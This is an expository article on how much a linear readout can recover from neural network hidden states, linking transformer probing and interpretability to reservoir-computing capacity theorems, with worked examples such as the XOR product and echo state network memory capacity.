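# How Much of a Neural Network's Computation a Linear Readout Can Recover, Across Depth and Time

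## Hidden states, linear readouts and the question of where a decision forms

A linear readout is a weighted sum of a neural network's internal numbers, plus a constant, fitted or chosen to recover a particular quantity. In reservoir computing, researchers drive a fixed and usually random dynamical system with an input signal and train only a linear readout of its state. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, researchers attach linear readouts to the intermediate layers of language models to find out what the model has computed so far, and sometimes to identify the layer at which its answer forms. Interpretability has far more experiments than theorems, while reservoir computing has exact theorems about how much a linear readout can recover. One of these theorems sets an upper limit on total capacity, which is the recoverable share of each target added up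 over a complete set of targets.

### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's position is its place in the text. A table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Most language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers.

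Each layer has two parts. Attention takes, for every position, a weighted mixture of information from the vectors at other positions and adds the result to the vector already there. In models that generate text, it draws only on the current position and earlier ones. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by another matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole step as

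$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The vector that the network holds at one layer and one position is a hidden state. A text of 100 tokens produces 9,700 of them in GPT-3, counting the embeddings as layer zero.

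Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the hidden state at any layer is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. They also point out that the coordinates of the stream have no special status, because rotating them all and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single entry of a hidden state therefore need not mean anything by itself, which is one reason to look at weighted sums of all the entries.

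After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, where the unembedding acts directly on the embedding. The best this model could do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any prediction that depends on tokens before the current one needs the layers in between.

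A recurrent network, the older design for text and other sequences, has a single state that it updates by combining the old state with each new input. Barez and colleagues trace the practice of examining such states to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Any information from earlier inputs that a recurrent network uses later must be carried forward in that one state. A transformer keeps a separate hidden state for every position, and attention can go back to the earlier ones. Its hidden states therefore vary with both depth, the number of layers applied so far, and position, the counterpart of time, while a recurrent network's state varies only with time. A reservoir is a recurrent system whose internal connections are left untrained.

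### Linear readouts and their scores

For a hidden state $h$ with entries $h_1, \dots, h_d$, a linear readout computes

$$\hat y = w_1 h_1 + \dots + w_d h_d + b.$$

A probe is a linear readout whose weights someone has fitted to predict a chosen label, such as whether a review is positive. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) starts from the fact that the unembedding is a linear readout too. Each token's score is a linear projection of the last hidden state, so by the end of the network, whatever decides the next token has to be in a form that a weighted sum can extract. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of a trained network and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. They attributed this entirely to a similar requirement at the last layer. That explanation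 covers only the label that the network has to output. For sentiment, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that probes do best in the middle layers and worse towards the end.

When the target $y$ is a number, the usual score is the share of its variance that the readout recovers:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E[(y - \hat y)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

The best linear readout's score lies between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means exact recovery, and 0 means the readout does no better than guessing the target's average every time. Researchers in reservoir computing call this best score the capacity for that target. When the target is a category, people more often report accuracy, the fraction of cases the readout gets right.

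A probe's accuracy means little unless we know how well guessing would do. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested a probe, in this case a small nonlinear network, on a task about the colours of objects. Across six models, the correct answer was among the probe's ten highest-scoring tokens 82 to 88% of the time. This is no better than a probe that ignores the hidden state and learns only which answers are common, which reaches about 88%. A control task, designed to show how much of a score comes from the probe itself, gave 88 to 99%.

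The score also depends on the inputs. Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linear decodability should specify the model, the location in it, the target, and the distribution of inputs. The target is then linearly represented at that location if a linear readout, for some choice of weights and constant, has an expected error below a stated tolerance. This tolerance sets a minimum $R^2$ if the error is squared error divided by the target's variance, or a minimum accuracy if the error is the misclassification rate.

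### Two signs and their product

A hidden state can completely determine a quantity that no linear readout can recover even partly. One example is a state made up of two numbers, $u$ and $v$, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, where the target is their product.

| $u$ | $v$ | $uv$ | $\lvert u+v\rvert - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
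| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Anyone who sees the state knows the product. Now take any linear readout $au + bv + c$ and work out its mean squared error. All the cross terms average to zero, because knowing $u$ alone makes both values of $uv$ equally likely, and the same goes for $v$. What remains is

$$E[(uv - au - bv - c)^2] = 1 + a^2 + b^2 + c^2.$$

The error is smallest when all three numbers are zero. That error is 1, which is the entire variance of the product, so $R^2 = 0$. With 0 and 1 in place of the signs, this is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, in which the answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A programming exercise, *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, fits a least-squares line to XOR and gets the same result in that coding, with both weights zero and an output of 0.5 everywhere.

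A linear probe on this state can classify better than chance even though it recovers none of the target's variance. No straight line separates the two +1 cases from the two −1 cases, a result from the early history of the field that Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) recall in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*. But a line can cut off one corner and so classify three of the four cases correctly. The probe could therefore reach 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

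A small MLP can make the product linearly readable. The product equals $|u+v| - 1$ (last column of the table), and the absolute value is the sum of two ReLU units, one applied to $u+v$ and the other to $-u-v$. Once a layer has added the outputs of these two units to the state, a readout that sums them and subtracts 1 recovers the product exactly.

Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg on a small transformer trained on Othello move sequences. Linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth layer. A stone's colour is the product of two signs, one for whether the stone belongs to the player about to move and one for that player's colour. A model can therefore encode whose turn it is and linearly encode who owns each stone, without linearly encoding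 the stones' colours.

Models often compute such products, which creates a problem for anyone fitting a probe. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses Samuel Marks's observation that the XOR of two features is often linearly readable inside language models. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature 1 using only examples in which feature 2 is absent. Feature 1 and the XOR always match on those examples, so the probe could learn either one. When feature 2 is present, they have opposite values. In the paper's toy model, both were linearly decodable, but decoding the XOR required weights about 2.4 times as large overall. The usual fitting methods penalise large weights, so they would tend to favour the plain feature, which may explain why probes generalise as well as they do.

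### Information usable by a limited reader

Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another, regardless of how much computation it takes to use the connection. By that measure, the pair $(u, v)$ carries one full bit about the product, and the data processing inequality says that no processing of the pair can increase that amount. The MLP above therefore added no information in Shannon's sense, but it allowed a linear readout to recover the product perfectly after failing completely on the original pair.

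Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a measure that registers the change. They fix a family $V$ of predictors that the reader may use. The usable information from $X$ to $Y$ is then the drop in the best achievable prediction loss when the reader gets to see $X$:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest expected value of $-\log f[x](y)$ over predictors $f$ in the family, and $\varnothing$ means no input. If the family contains every possible predictor, the usable information is Shannon's mutual information. If it contains only Gaussian predictors with variance $1/2$ and a mean that is linear in $x$, the loss is the squared error plus a constant, and the usable information is $R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y)$. The capacity used in reservoir computing is therefore this linear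 usable information divided by the variance of the target. For the two signs, the capacity is 0 before the MLP and 1 after it.

Xu and colleagues use the example of encryption. With unlimited computation, one could recover a message from its encrypted form, so the two versions carry equal Shannon information about any label, such as the topic. But a person or an ordinary text classifier can predict the topic only from the decrypted version. Decryption therefore creates usable information, and so does much of the processing in a deep network. Usable information can also be easier to estimate. Shannon information is very hard to estimate between vectors with thousands of entries, whereas for linear readers with bounded weights and data, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error for usable information shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

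In a transformer, the data processing inequality applies to all the hidden states of a layer taken together, but a single position can gain information about the text from one layer to the next because attention brings it in from other positions. If a probe at the last token fails at layer 10 and succeeds at layer 11, we can't tell from its score alone whether the information had just arrived or had been there for several layers in a form that a weighted sum could not extract.

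### Present, decodable, used

Claims about what a network "knows" at some layer mix up three questions: whether the hidden state contains a quantity, whether a linear readout can recover it, and whether the network uses it to produce the output.

Showing that a hidden state contains information about a quantity requires different evidence from showing that the network uses it. A powerful nonlinear decoder gives a better estimate of whether the information is present, but Lee and colleagues note in their account of the probing literature that a decoder with enough capacity may learn to solve the task itself. A linear probe is less able to do that, but when it fails, the information may be either missing or present in a form the probe cannot read. Neither kind of probe shows whether the network uses the information. To test that, Lee and colleagues require an intervention in which a researcher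 changes the hidden state in a specified way during a run and checks whether the output changes as it should if the network relied on the quantity.

A good deal of experimental evidence shows that some readable information plays no part in a model's output. Information that decoders fail to recover can also affect the output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* studied function vectors, which push a model into performing a task when added to its hidden states. The study then tried to read the answers from the hidden states of ordinary runs. The simplest method, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer, worked for 61 of 72 combinations of model and task. Another 6 needed a fitted decoder, in 5 cases a nonlinear one. For the remaining 5, every decoder the study tried failed, even though steering worked. These cases are a small fraction, and a better decoder might reduce their number,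 but they show that a failed readout does not prove that a layer plays no part in a task.

### Why people want to know where an answer settles

Much of the interest in where a decision forms is practical. If the answer is already fixed halfway through the network, an engineer can stop the computation there and save the rest, a technique called early exiting. Someone who wants to change the answer has to intervene before the layers that merely pass it on. The question also matters for safety. Barez and colleagues list intentions that don't appear in a model's output among the cases that require looking inside the model, and a monitor that reads hidden states has to know which layers to read. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) treat each layer as a small revision of a running guess about the next token. They found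 that the sequence of guesses could be used to detect malicious inputs with high accuracy.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) cites observations that the last layers often barely change the residual stream, and concludes that the early layers determine the final prediction. This conclusion does not follow from the size of the changes alone, because when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a very small addition can change which one ranks higher.

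The decision depth, the layer at which the answer counts as settled, can also be defined in several reasonable ways. Suppose a model's answer depends on $uv$, the product of the two signs. At layer 5, attention copies $u$ and $v$ to the last position. At layer 20 an MLP computes their product, and at layer 30 another MLP converts the product into the direction that the unembedding matches with the right token. From layer 5 onwards the last hidden state determines the answer, and changing $u$ at its original position no longer has any effect. A linear probe for the product recovers nothing until layer 20, and applying the unembedding at every layer doesn't produce the answer until layer 30. The decision depth could therefore reasonably be 5, 20 or 30, a range of 25 layers in a model that does nothing unusual.

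## What a linear readout can extract from a dynamical system

Reservoir computing trains only the readout, so what the best linear readout can recover depends only on how the system's state varies with the input. This makes exact results possible.

### Echo state networks and liquid state machines

*Connectivity, Dynamics, and Memory in Reservoir Computing with Binary and Analog Neurons* (Büsing, Schrauwen and Legenstein, 2010) describes two independent origins of the method. *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (Jaeger, 2001) proposed the echo state network, mainly as an engineering tool. *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States* (Maass, Natschläger and Markram, 2002) proposed the liquid state machine as a model of how brain circuits process a changing input. Engineers have since used such systems to predict chaotic signals, recognise speech and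 control robots.

An echo state network is a recurrent network with random internal connections. In its basic form, it updates its state by the rule

$$x_t = \tanh(W x_{t-1} + W_{\mathrm{in}} z_t).$$

Here $z_t$ is the input at time $t$, and $x_t$ is the state, a list of $N$ numbers. The matrix $W$ holds the weights of the internal connections, $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ holds the weights from the input, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. An experimenter picks both matrices at random and keeps them fixed. The output is a linear readout, $\hat y_t = w^\top x_t + b$, and training sets only $w$ and $b$.

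In one of Jaeger's examples, a network of 100 units, with about 5% of the possible internal connections, received the sine wave $\sin(t/5)$ as input. The target was half the seventh power of that wave. Jaeger ran the network for 300 steps and discarded the first 100, so that the arbitrary starting state no longer mattered. He then fitted the output weights to the remaining 200 states with a single least-squares regression. (The output unit also applied a fixed tanh, which he inverted before fitting.) On new data the mean squared error was about $4 \times 10^{-15}$, while the target's variance is about 0.05. A weighted sum cannot raise anything to the seventh power, but the units had already distorted the sine wave in many different ways, and the regression weighted these distortions so that their sum matched the target.

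Maass and colleagues compare their system to a liquid into which someone drops pebbles. The ripples at any moment depend on both recent and earlier pebbles, even though the liquid's only resting state is a flat surface. In their model, a "liquid" turns the input so far into a current state, and a readout receives only that state.

Liquid state machines can provably approximate any time-invariant computation with fading memory if the available liquids produce different states for different inputs and the available readouts can approximate any continuous function of the state. The theorem covers an entire class of machines, which may be as large as the task requires, so it does not specify how much a linear readout can recover from one particular system with $N$ state variables.

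### Fading memory

A readout that sees only the current state works reliably only if the input history determines that state. Otherwise, two runs with the same inputs could end in different states because they started differently, and one set of weights might not work for both. Jaeger therefore defines a network as having echo states if the complete input history uniquely determines the current state.

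Fading memory is the related condition that inputs from long ago hardly affect the current state. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$, there must be a number of steps $h$ and a margin $\delta$ such that two input histories within $\delta$ of each other over the last $h$ steps lead to states within $\varepsilon$ of each other, however much the earlier inputs differ. Jaeger proves that a network with echo states has this property if its inputs and states are bounded and its update rule is continuous.

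A largest singular value of $W$ below 1 guarantees echo states. This value is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Suppose it is 0.9, and two copies of the network start in different states but receive the same inputs. At each step, multiplying by $W$ shrinks the difference between the copies by at least a tenth, adding the same input to both leaves the difference unchanged, and applying tanh never increases it. After 50 steps, less than 1% of the original difference remains.

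The test is stricter than necessary. Jaeger found that, in practice, networks had echo states whenever the largest eigenvalue of $W$ was below 1 in absolute value. If that value is above 1, a tanh network cannot have echo states when a constant input of zero is allowed. It still might with other inputs, so fading memory depends on the range of inputs as well as on the system. Jaeger's example is a single unit with an internal weight of 2. Under zero input, it settles near +0.96 or −0.96, depending on where it started. If the inputs always lie between 3 and 4, the starting point soon stops affecting the unit's state.

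### Capacity for past inputs

A sine wave is an easy input, because its phase at one moment determines its entire past. To measure memory, researchers use inputs that are random and independent from one step to the next, so that the only way to recover an old input is from traces of it in the state. The memory capacity at lag $\tau$ is the $R^2$ of the best linear readout when the target is the input from $\tau$ steps ago:

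$$\mathrm{MC}_\tau = 1 - \frac{\min_{w,b} E[(z_{t-\tau} - w^\top x_t - b)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(z_t)}.$$

In *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks*, Jaeger trained a linear readout to recover past inputs from a network of 20 units. The inputs were spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives them a variance of about 0.083. On new data, the mean squared error was 0.0000047 for the input 4 steps back, 0.0007 at 8 steps, 0.04 at 16 and 0.12 at 20. The readout recovered almost all of the variance at lag 4, 99% at lag 8 and about half at lag 16. At lag 20 it did worse than a constant guess, which can happen on new data when a readout is fitted to limited data, but not with the best possible readout.

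The sum of these capacities over all lags is the memory capacity of the network. Jaeger proved that it never exceeds $N$, and that a linear network (one without the tanh) reaches $N$ for almost every random choice of weights. In a linear network, the input from $\tau$ steps ago contributes $W^\tau W_{\mathrm{in}} z_{t-\tau}$ to the state. *Memory of Recurrent Networks* reports the more precise result that a linear network's memory capacity equals the number of linearly independent vectors among $W_{\mathrm{in}}, W W_{\mathrm{in}}, W^2 W_{\mathrm{in}}$ and so on, which is the rank of the controllability matrix from control theory.

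### Capacity for any function of the past

The same definition works for any target $y$ that is a function of the inputs so far and has finite variance, such as the square of the last input or the product of the last two. To find the best readout, measure the target and the state variables from their averages, so that the constant $b$ drops out. Let $\Gamma$ be the covariance matrix of the state variables, and let $r$ be the list of their covariances with the target. The mean squared error of a readout with weights $w$ is

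$$\mathrm{Var}(y) - 2 w^\top r + w^\top \Gamma w.$$

It is smallest when $\Gamma w = r$, so the best weights are $w = \Gamma^{-1} r$. Putting them back into the error gives the capacity

$$C(y) = \frac{r^\top \Gamma^{-1} r}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

*Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2025) uses this formula for past inputs. *Information Processing Capacity of Stationary Physical Systems* (Ramachandran and Massar, 2026) uses the version without subtracted averages for systems whose state depends only on the present input.

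A linear network with one unit shows how the formula works. Let $x_t = a x_{t-1} + z_t$, with $a$ between 0 and 1. The state is then $z_t + a z_{t-1} + a^2 z_{t-2} + \dots$, and the formula gives

$$\mathrm{MC}_\tau = (1 - a^2)\, a^{2\tau}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, the capacities at lags 0, 1 and 2 are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.05. With $a = 0.9$, they are 0.19, 0.15 and 0.12, a much slower decline. In both cases the capacities over all lags sum to 1, so a larger $a$ raises the capacity for old inputs and lowers it for recent ones by the same total amount.

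Targets that are nonlinear in the inputs test more than memory. Büsing and colleagues fed random inputs of +1 and −1 to networks of tanh-like units and used a linear classifier to read out the parity of several past inputs, which is whether an odd or even number of them had a given sign. For two inputs, parity is the product of the two signs, and a linear readout of the signs alone recovers none of it. If a linear readout of the network's state recovers a product of past inputs, the network must have computed that product.

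### The limit on total capacity

A system's total capacity is the sum of its capacities over a set of targets $y_1, y_2, \dots$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The targets must be mutually uncorrelated, because a system that recovers $y$ also recovers $2y$, and including both would count the same ability twice. The set must also be complete, meaning that weighted sums of its members, plus a constant, can approximate any finite-variance function of the input history.

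For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the standard choice is Legendre polynomials and their products. These include rescaled copies of the past inputs $z_{t-\tau}$, terms such as $3z_{t-\tau}^2 - 1$ and $z_{t-1} z_{t-2}$, and infinitely many terms with higher powers. Benavoli, Binder and Chen (2026), in *Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels*, count 20,030,010 products of degree 10 alone when the lags go up to 20.

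Dambre and colleagues proved in 2012 that all these capacities together cannot exceed the number of linearly independent state variables:

$$\sum_l C(y_l) \le \mathrm{rank}(\Gamma) \le N.$$

State variables are linearly independent here if none of them is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. The theorem assumes that inputs are independent from step to step, and it holds in the limit of unlimited data. If the system has fading memory, the first inequality becomes an equality, so a system with $N$ linearly independent state variables has a total capacity of exactly $N$, whether it is a neural network, an electronic circuit or a tank of water.

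Simulations support this. In *A refined information processing capacity metric allows an in-depth analysis of memory*, Schulte to Brinke, Dick and colleagues (2023) measured the total capacity of a 50-unit echo state network while varying the strength of its inputs and internal connections. When the factor scaling the internal connections was below 1, the total stayed close to 50 at every input strength. When the factor was above 1, the total fell if the inputs were weak, the regime where Jaeger's analysis predicts a loss of echo states.

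$N$ is the number of values that the readout receives, which can be far smaller than the system's number of degrees of freedom. Ramachandran and Massar sent laser pulses through an optical fibre and gave the readout the light power in separate bands of the output spectrum. The number of bands limits the total, however complicated the physics in the fibre. *Quantum Reservoir Computing* (2026) makes the same point about quantum systems, whose formal state space can be enormous even when an experimenter measures only a few quantities.

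### The proof as a projection

The proof treats random quantities with mean 0 and finite variance as vectors, where the inner product of $f$ and $g$ is $E[fg]$. The squared length of a vector is then its variance, and uncorrelated quantities are perpendicular. The $N$ state variables are vectors in this space, and the linear readouts form the subspace they span. Its dimension $K$ is the number of linearly independent state variables, so $K \le N$.

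We first replace the state variables with $K$ uncorrelated weighted sums of them, $e_1, \dots, e_K$, each with variance 1. This does not change any capacity, because any weighted sum of the old variables is also a weighted sum of the new ones, and vice versa.

Next, find the best readout for a target $y$ of variance 1. The closest point to $y$ in the subspace is its perpendicular projection,

$$\hat y = E[e_1 y]\, e_1 + \dots + E[e_K y]\, e_K.$$

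By Pythagoras, the variance of $y$ is the variance of $\hat y$ plus the squared error. The capacity is therefore the squared length of the projection:

$$C(y) = E[e_1 y]^2 + \dots + E[e_K y]^2.$$

Ramachandran and Massar describe this as the squared cosine of the angle between the target and the subspace. It is 1 if the target lies in the subspace and 0 if the target is perpendicular to it.

Now add up the capacities of all the targets. Every term is a square, so the order of summation does not matter, and we can collect the terms that belong to each $e_i$:

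$$\sum_l C(y_l) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big( \sum_l E[e_i y_l]^2 \Big).$$

The inner sum is the squared length of the projection of $e_i$ onto the span of the targets. A projection is never longer than the original vector, so each inner sum is at most 1 and the total is at most $K$, which proves the bound.

The inner sum equals 1 exactly when $e_i$ lies in the space spanned by the targets. Since the targets are complete, that space contains every zero-mean, finite-variance function of the input history. Each state variable is such a function because the system has fading memory. All $K$ inner sums therefore equal 1, and the total capacity is $K$.

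Without fading memory, the total can be as low as zero. An example is a single state variable that starts at +1 or −1 at random and follows the rule $x_t = x_{t-1} z_t$, where the inputs $z_t$ are also random values of +1 and −1. Changing any input reverses the sign of every later state, so the influence of old inputs never fades. The state is always the starting sign multiplied by all the inputs since. Because the starting sign is random, the state is uncorrelated with every function of the inputs, and every capacity is 0. Noise reduces the total for a similar reason. *Innovation Capacity of Dynamical Learning Systems* (Polloreno, 2026) shows that the missing part is capacity for functions that involve the noise.

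The proof also shows that a linear processing step cannot raise the total capacity. Multiplying the state by a matrix produces weighted sums of the old variables, which cannot span a larger subspace than those variables do. *A hidden bottleneck in classical and quantum linear reservoir computing* (2026) uses this to show that a linear reservoir without memory of its own adds nothing to the total capacity of the signals fed into it.

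### Two states with the same total

The two independent, evenly balanced signs from the first section, $u$ and $v$, illustrate the theorem. A function of two signs has only four values, one for each combination, so we can write it as a constant plus a weighted sum of $u$, $v$ and $uv$. These three are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and therefore form a complete set of targets.

The state $(u, v)$ contains $u$ and $v$ themselves, so the capacity for each is 1. The capacity for their product is 0, as we saw, so the total is 2.

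Now take the state $(u+v, uv)$. Its two variables are uncorrelated, with variances 2 and 1, so

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the target $u$, the covariances are $r = (1, 0)$, and the formula gives a capacity of 1/2. The best readout is $(u+v)/2$, which equals $u$ when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. The same holds for $v$. For the target $uv$, $r = (0, 1)$ and the capacity is 1, so the total is again 2.

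| State | Capacity for $u$ | Capacity for $v$ | Capacity for $uv$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(u, v)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $(u+v,\ uv)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| $(u, v, u+v)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $(u, v, uv)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A linear readout can recover the product from the second state but not from the first, though it now recovers only half of each input. Some loss was unavoidable because the state has only two variables. If $u$ is the present input to a system and $v$ the previous one, moving from the first state to the second reduces the memory capacity from 2 to 1, and the remaining capacity of 1 goes to the product, a nonlinear function of the inputs.

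The third row adds the variable $u+v$. Any readout of the enlarged state has the form $au + bv + c(u+v)$, which equals $(a+c)u + (b+c)v$. A readout of $u$ and $v$ alone could already compute that, so the total stays at 2. The matrix $\Gamma$ now has no inverse, because its third row is the sum of the first two. Ramachandran and Massar handle such cases with the pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix only along the directions in which the state varies.

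Adding $uv$ instead, as in the last row, raises the total to 3. Adding more variables could not raise it further, because at most three nonconstant functions of two signs can be mutually uncorrelated.

Linear independence is a much weaker condition than statistical independence. In the state $(u+v, uv)$, the first variable completely determines the second, but the second still adds a full unit of capacity. This state has the same total capacity as $(u, v)$, although it carries only 1.5 bits of Shannon information compared with 2 bits for $(u, v)$. The missing information is which of the two signs was positive when $u+v = 0$.

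### What the total counts

Total capacity includes partial recovery, so a readout may not recover $N$ of the chosen targets well even when the total is $N$. A total of 2 could consist of two targets recovered perfectly or 200 targets at 1% each. Polloreno proves that the total is the same for every complete set of targets, but how it divides among them depends on the set. For the state $(u+v, uv)$, we could replace the targets $u$ and $v$ with their rescaled sum $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and difference $(u-v)/\sqrt2$, which are also uncorrelated. The capacities for the sum, difference and product are then 1, 0 and 1.

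The capacity for a target can change greatly with the input distribution, even if the state variables stay the same. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ are still independent but each is +1 in 90% of cases. Each sign then has mean 0.8 and variance 0.36, and the product has variance 0.59. The formula gives the state $(u, v)$ a capacity of 0.78 for the product, compared with 0 for evenly balanced signs. The state still contains only $u$ and $v$, but a weighted sum of them can now partly predict the product, because the product is usually +1, and when it is −1, one of the signs is −1 as well. The total capacity is still 2. The capacities for $u$, $v$ and $uv$ can't be added to get it, because these targets are now correlated and no longer form a valid set. *Quantum Reservoir Computing* therefore recommends reporting capacities together with the input distribution, the targets and the fitting procedure,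 and not as fixed properties of a system. Ballarin and colleagues show that rescaling the inputs can also change a network's memory capacity.

The theorem also doesn't account for how strongly the state represents a quantity. Dividing a state variable by a million doesn't change any capacity, since the readout can multiply its weight by a million. Real computers and instruments have limited precision, so weak traces can disappear. Jaeger's tutorial describes a random linear network with 400 units whose memory capacity should have been 400 but measured about 120, because rounding errors had accumulated over the longer lags. Internal weights chosen to carry each input around the state almost without shrinking it brought the measured capacity close to 400.

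Limited data have the opposite effect and make measured capacities too high on average, because a regression always finds some accidental match between the state and the target. With 50 state variables and 1,000 samples, a random target unrelated to the state gets an average $R^2$ of about 0.05. A thousand such targets would add about 50 to the total, which equals the theorem's limit for all targets together. Ramachandran and Massar show that this bias shrinks in proportion to one over the number of samples, and they use this to correct for it. A common alternative is to set small capacities to zero if they fail a significance test. Benavoli and colleagues object that the usual version of this test doesn't account for the huge number of targets, so too many accidental matches pass.

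Even with unlimited data and perfect precision, the total capacity does not show which functions a system computes or whether anything uses them. The capacity formula contains only the covariances of the state variables with each other and with the target, and has no term for an output or any later effect of the state. If $(u+v, uv)$ were the state of one component in a larger machine, and the rest of the machine used only $u+v$, the capacity for $uv$ would still be 1.

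## Why the same total capacity can hide very different computations

A system with fading memory and $N$ linearly independent state variables has a total capacity of $N$, whatever it computes. It may use all of this capacity to reproduce past inputs, or most of it to compute their products and powers. Researchers call this the trade-off between memory and nonlinearity. A reservoir's balance between the two depends largely on the size of its inputs and the strength of its internal connections.

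### Trading memory for nonlinearity

The trade-off already appears in a single unit. Suppose the unit receives the present input $u$ and the two inputs before it, $v$ and $w$, each +1 or −1 at random, and has the state

$$x = \tanh(g(u+v+w)),$$

where $g$ sets the input scale. For these inputs, $x$ is exactly a weighted sum of $u$, $v$, $w$ and the product $uvw$, which are mutually uncorrelated. The unit's total capacity of 1 therefore divides among these four targets.

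| Input scale $g$ | Capacity for $u$, $v$ and $w$ together | Capacity for $uvw$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

For small $s$, $\tanh(s)$ is about $s - s^3/3$, so at $g = 0.1$ the state is almost a plain sum of the inputs. At $g = 10$ the state is practically +1 or −1 and shows only which sign most of the inputs have.

Stronger internal connections also make a network's computation more nonlinear. The usual measure of their strength is the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of $W$. Raising it makes traces of old inputs last longer, and these traces pass through tanh again at every step. By the time an input is ten steps old, the network has applied tanh to it eleven times and mixed it with ten later inputs.

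Matsumura and Haga (2025), in *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks*, varied the input size and spectral radius of tanh networks with 200 to 1,000 units and very little internal noise. The inputs were random zeros and ones, and the target was the XOR of the present input and the one ten steps earlier, which requires remembering the earlier input and multiplying it by the present one. When the inputs and spectral radius were small, the networks were effectively linear and their capacity for XOR was zero. Larger inputs raised this capacity to a high level, more abruptly in larger networks. It fell again when very large inputs pushed the units to +1 or −1, or when the spectral radius was high enough to make the network chaotic.

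Simple recall followed the opposite pattern. When the target was the input from 30 steps earlier, the networks did well in the linear regime, but their capacity for this target dropped to zero as they became nonlinear.

### One network with a memory capacity of 1 or N

The memory capacity counts only the recall of past inputs, so it changes as a network moves along this trade-off. Ballarin and colleagues proved that, for a given random network of $N$ units, changing only the scale of the inputs can take the memory capacity from its maximum, $N$, to its minimum, 1.

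The proof uses inputs chosen at random from $+\sigma$ and $-\sigma$, and a simplified version of tanh. This function leaves any number between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ unchanged, returns exactly +1 above some value $D$ and exactly −1 below $-D$, and rises smoothly in between. The largest singular value of $W$, written $\lVert W \rVert$, must be below 1, and every unit must receive some input. The smallest and largest absolute input weights are $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$.

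Large inputs saturate the network. Each unit receives at least $c_{\min}\sigma$ in absolute value from the input. From the other units it receives at most $\sqrt{N}\,\lVert W \rVert$, because a state with $N$ entries between −1 and 1 has a length of at most $\sqrt{N}$. So if

$$\sigma > \frac{\sqrt{N}\,\lVert W \rVert + D}{c_{\min}},$$

the input always outweighs the rest and pushes every unit onto a flat part of the function. The network then has only two possible states, one for each sign of the present input. A readout recovers the present input perfectly and earlier inputs not at all, which gives a memory capacity of 1.

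Small inputs keep the network linear. The contributions of all past inputs to any unit add up to at most $\sqrt{N}\,c_{\max}\sigma\,(1 + \lVert W \rVert + \lVert W \rVert^2 + \dots)$. This stays below $\delta$ if

$$\sigma < \frac{\delta\,(1 - \lVert W \rVert)}{\sqrt{N}\,c_{\max}}.$$

Every unit then stays in the range where the function returns its input unchanged, so the network is exactly linear. Almost every random linear network has a memory capacity of $N$.

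To study the range between the two extremes that the theorem covers, Ballarin and colleagues simulated networks of 30 units with three kinds of random connections. With small inputs, capacity came close to the maximum of 30 for some kinds of connections. As the inputs grew, it fell to 1 for all three.

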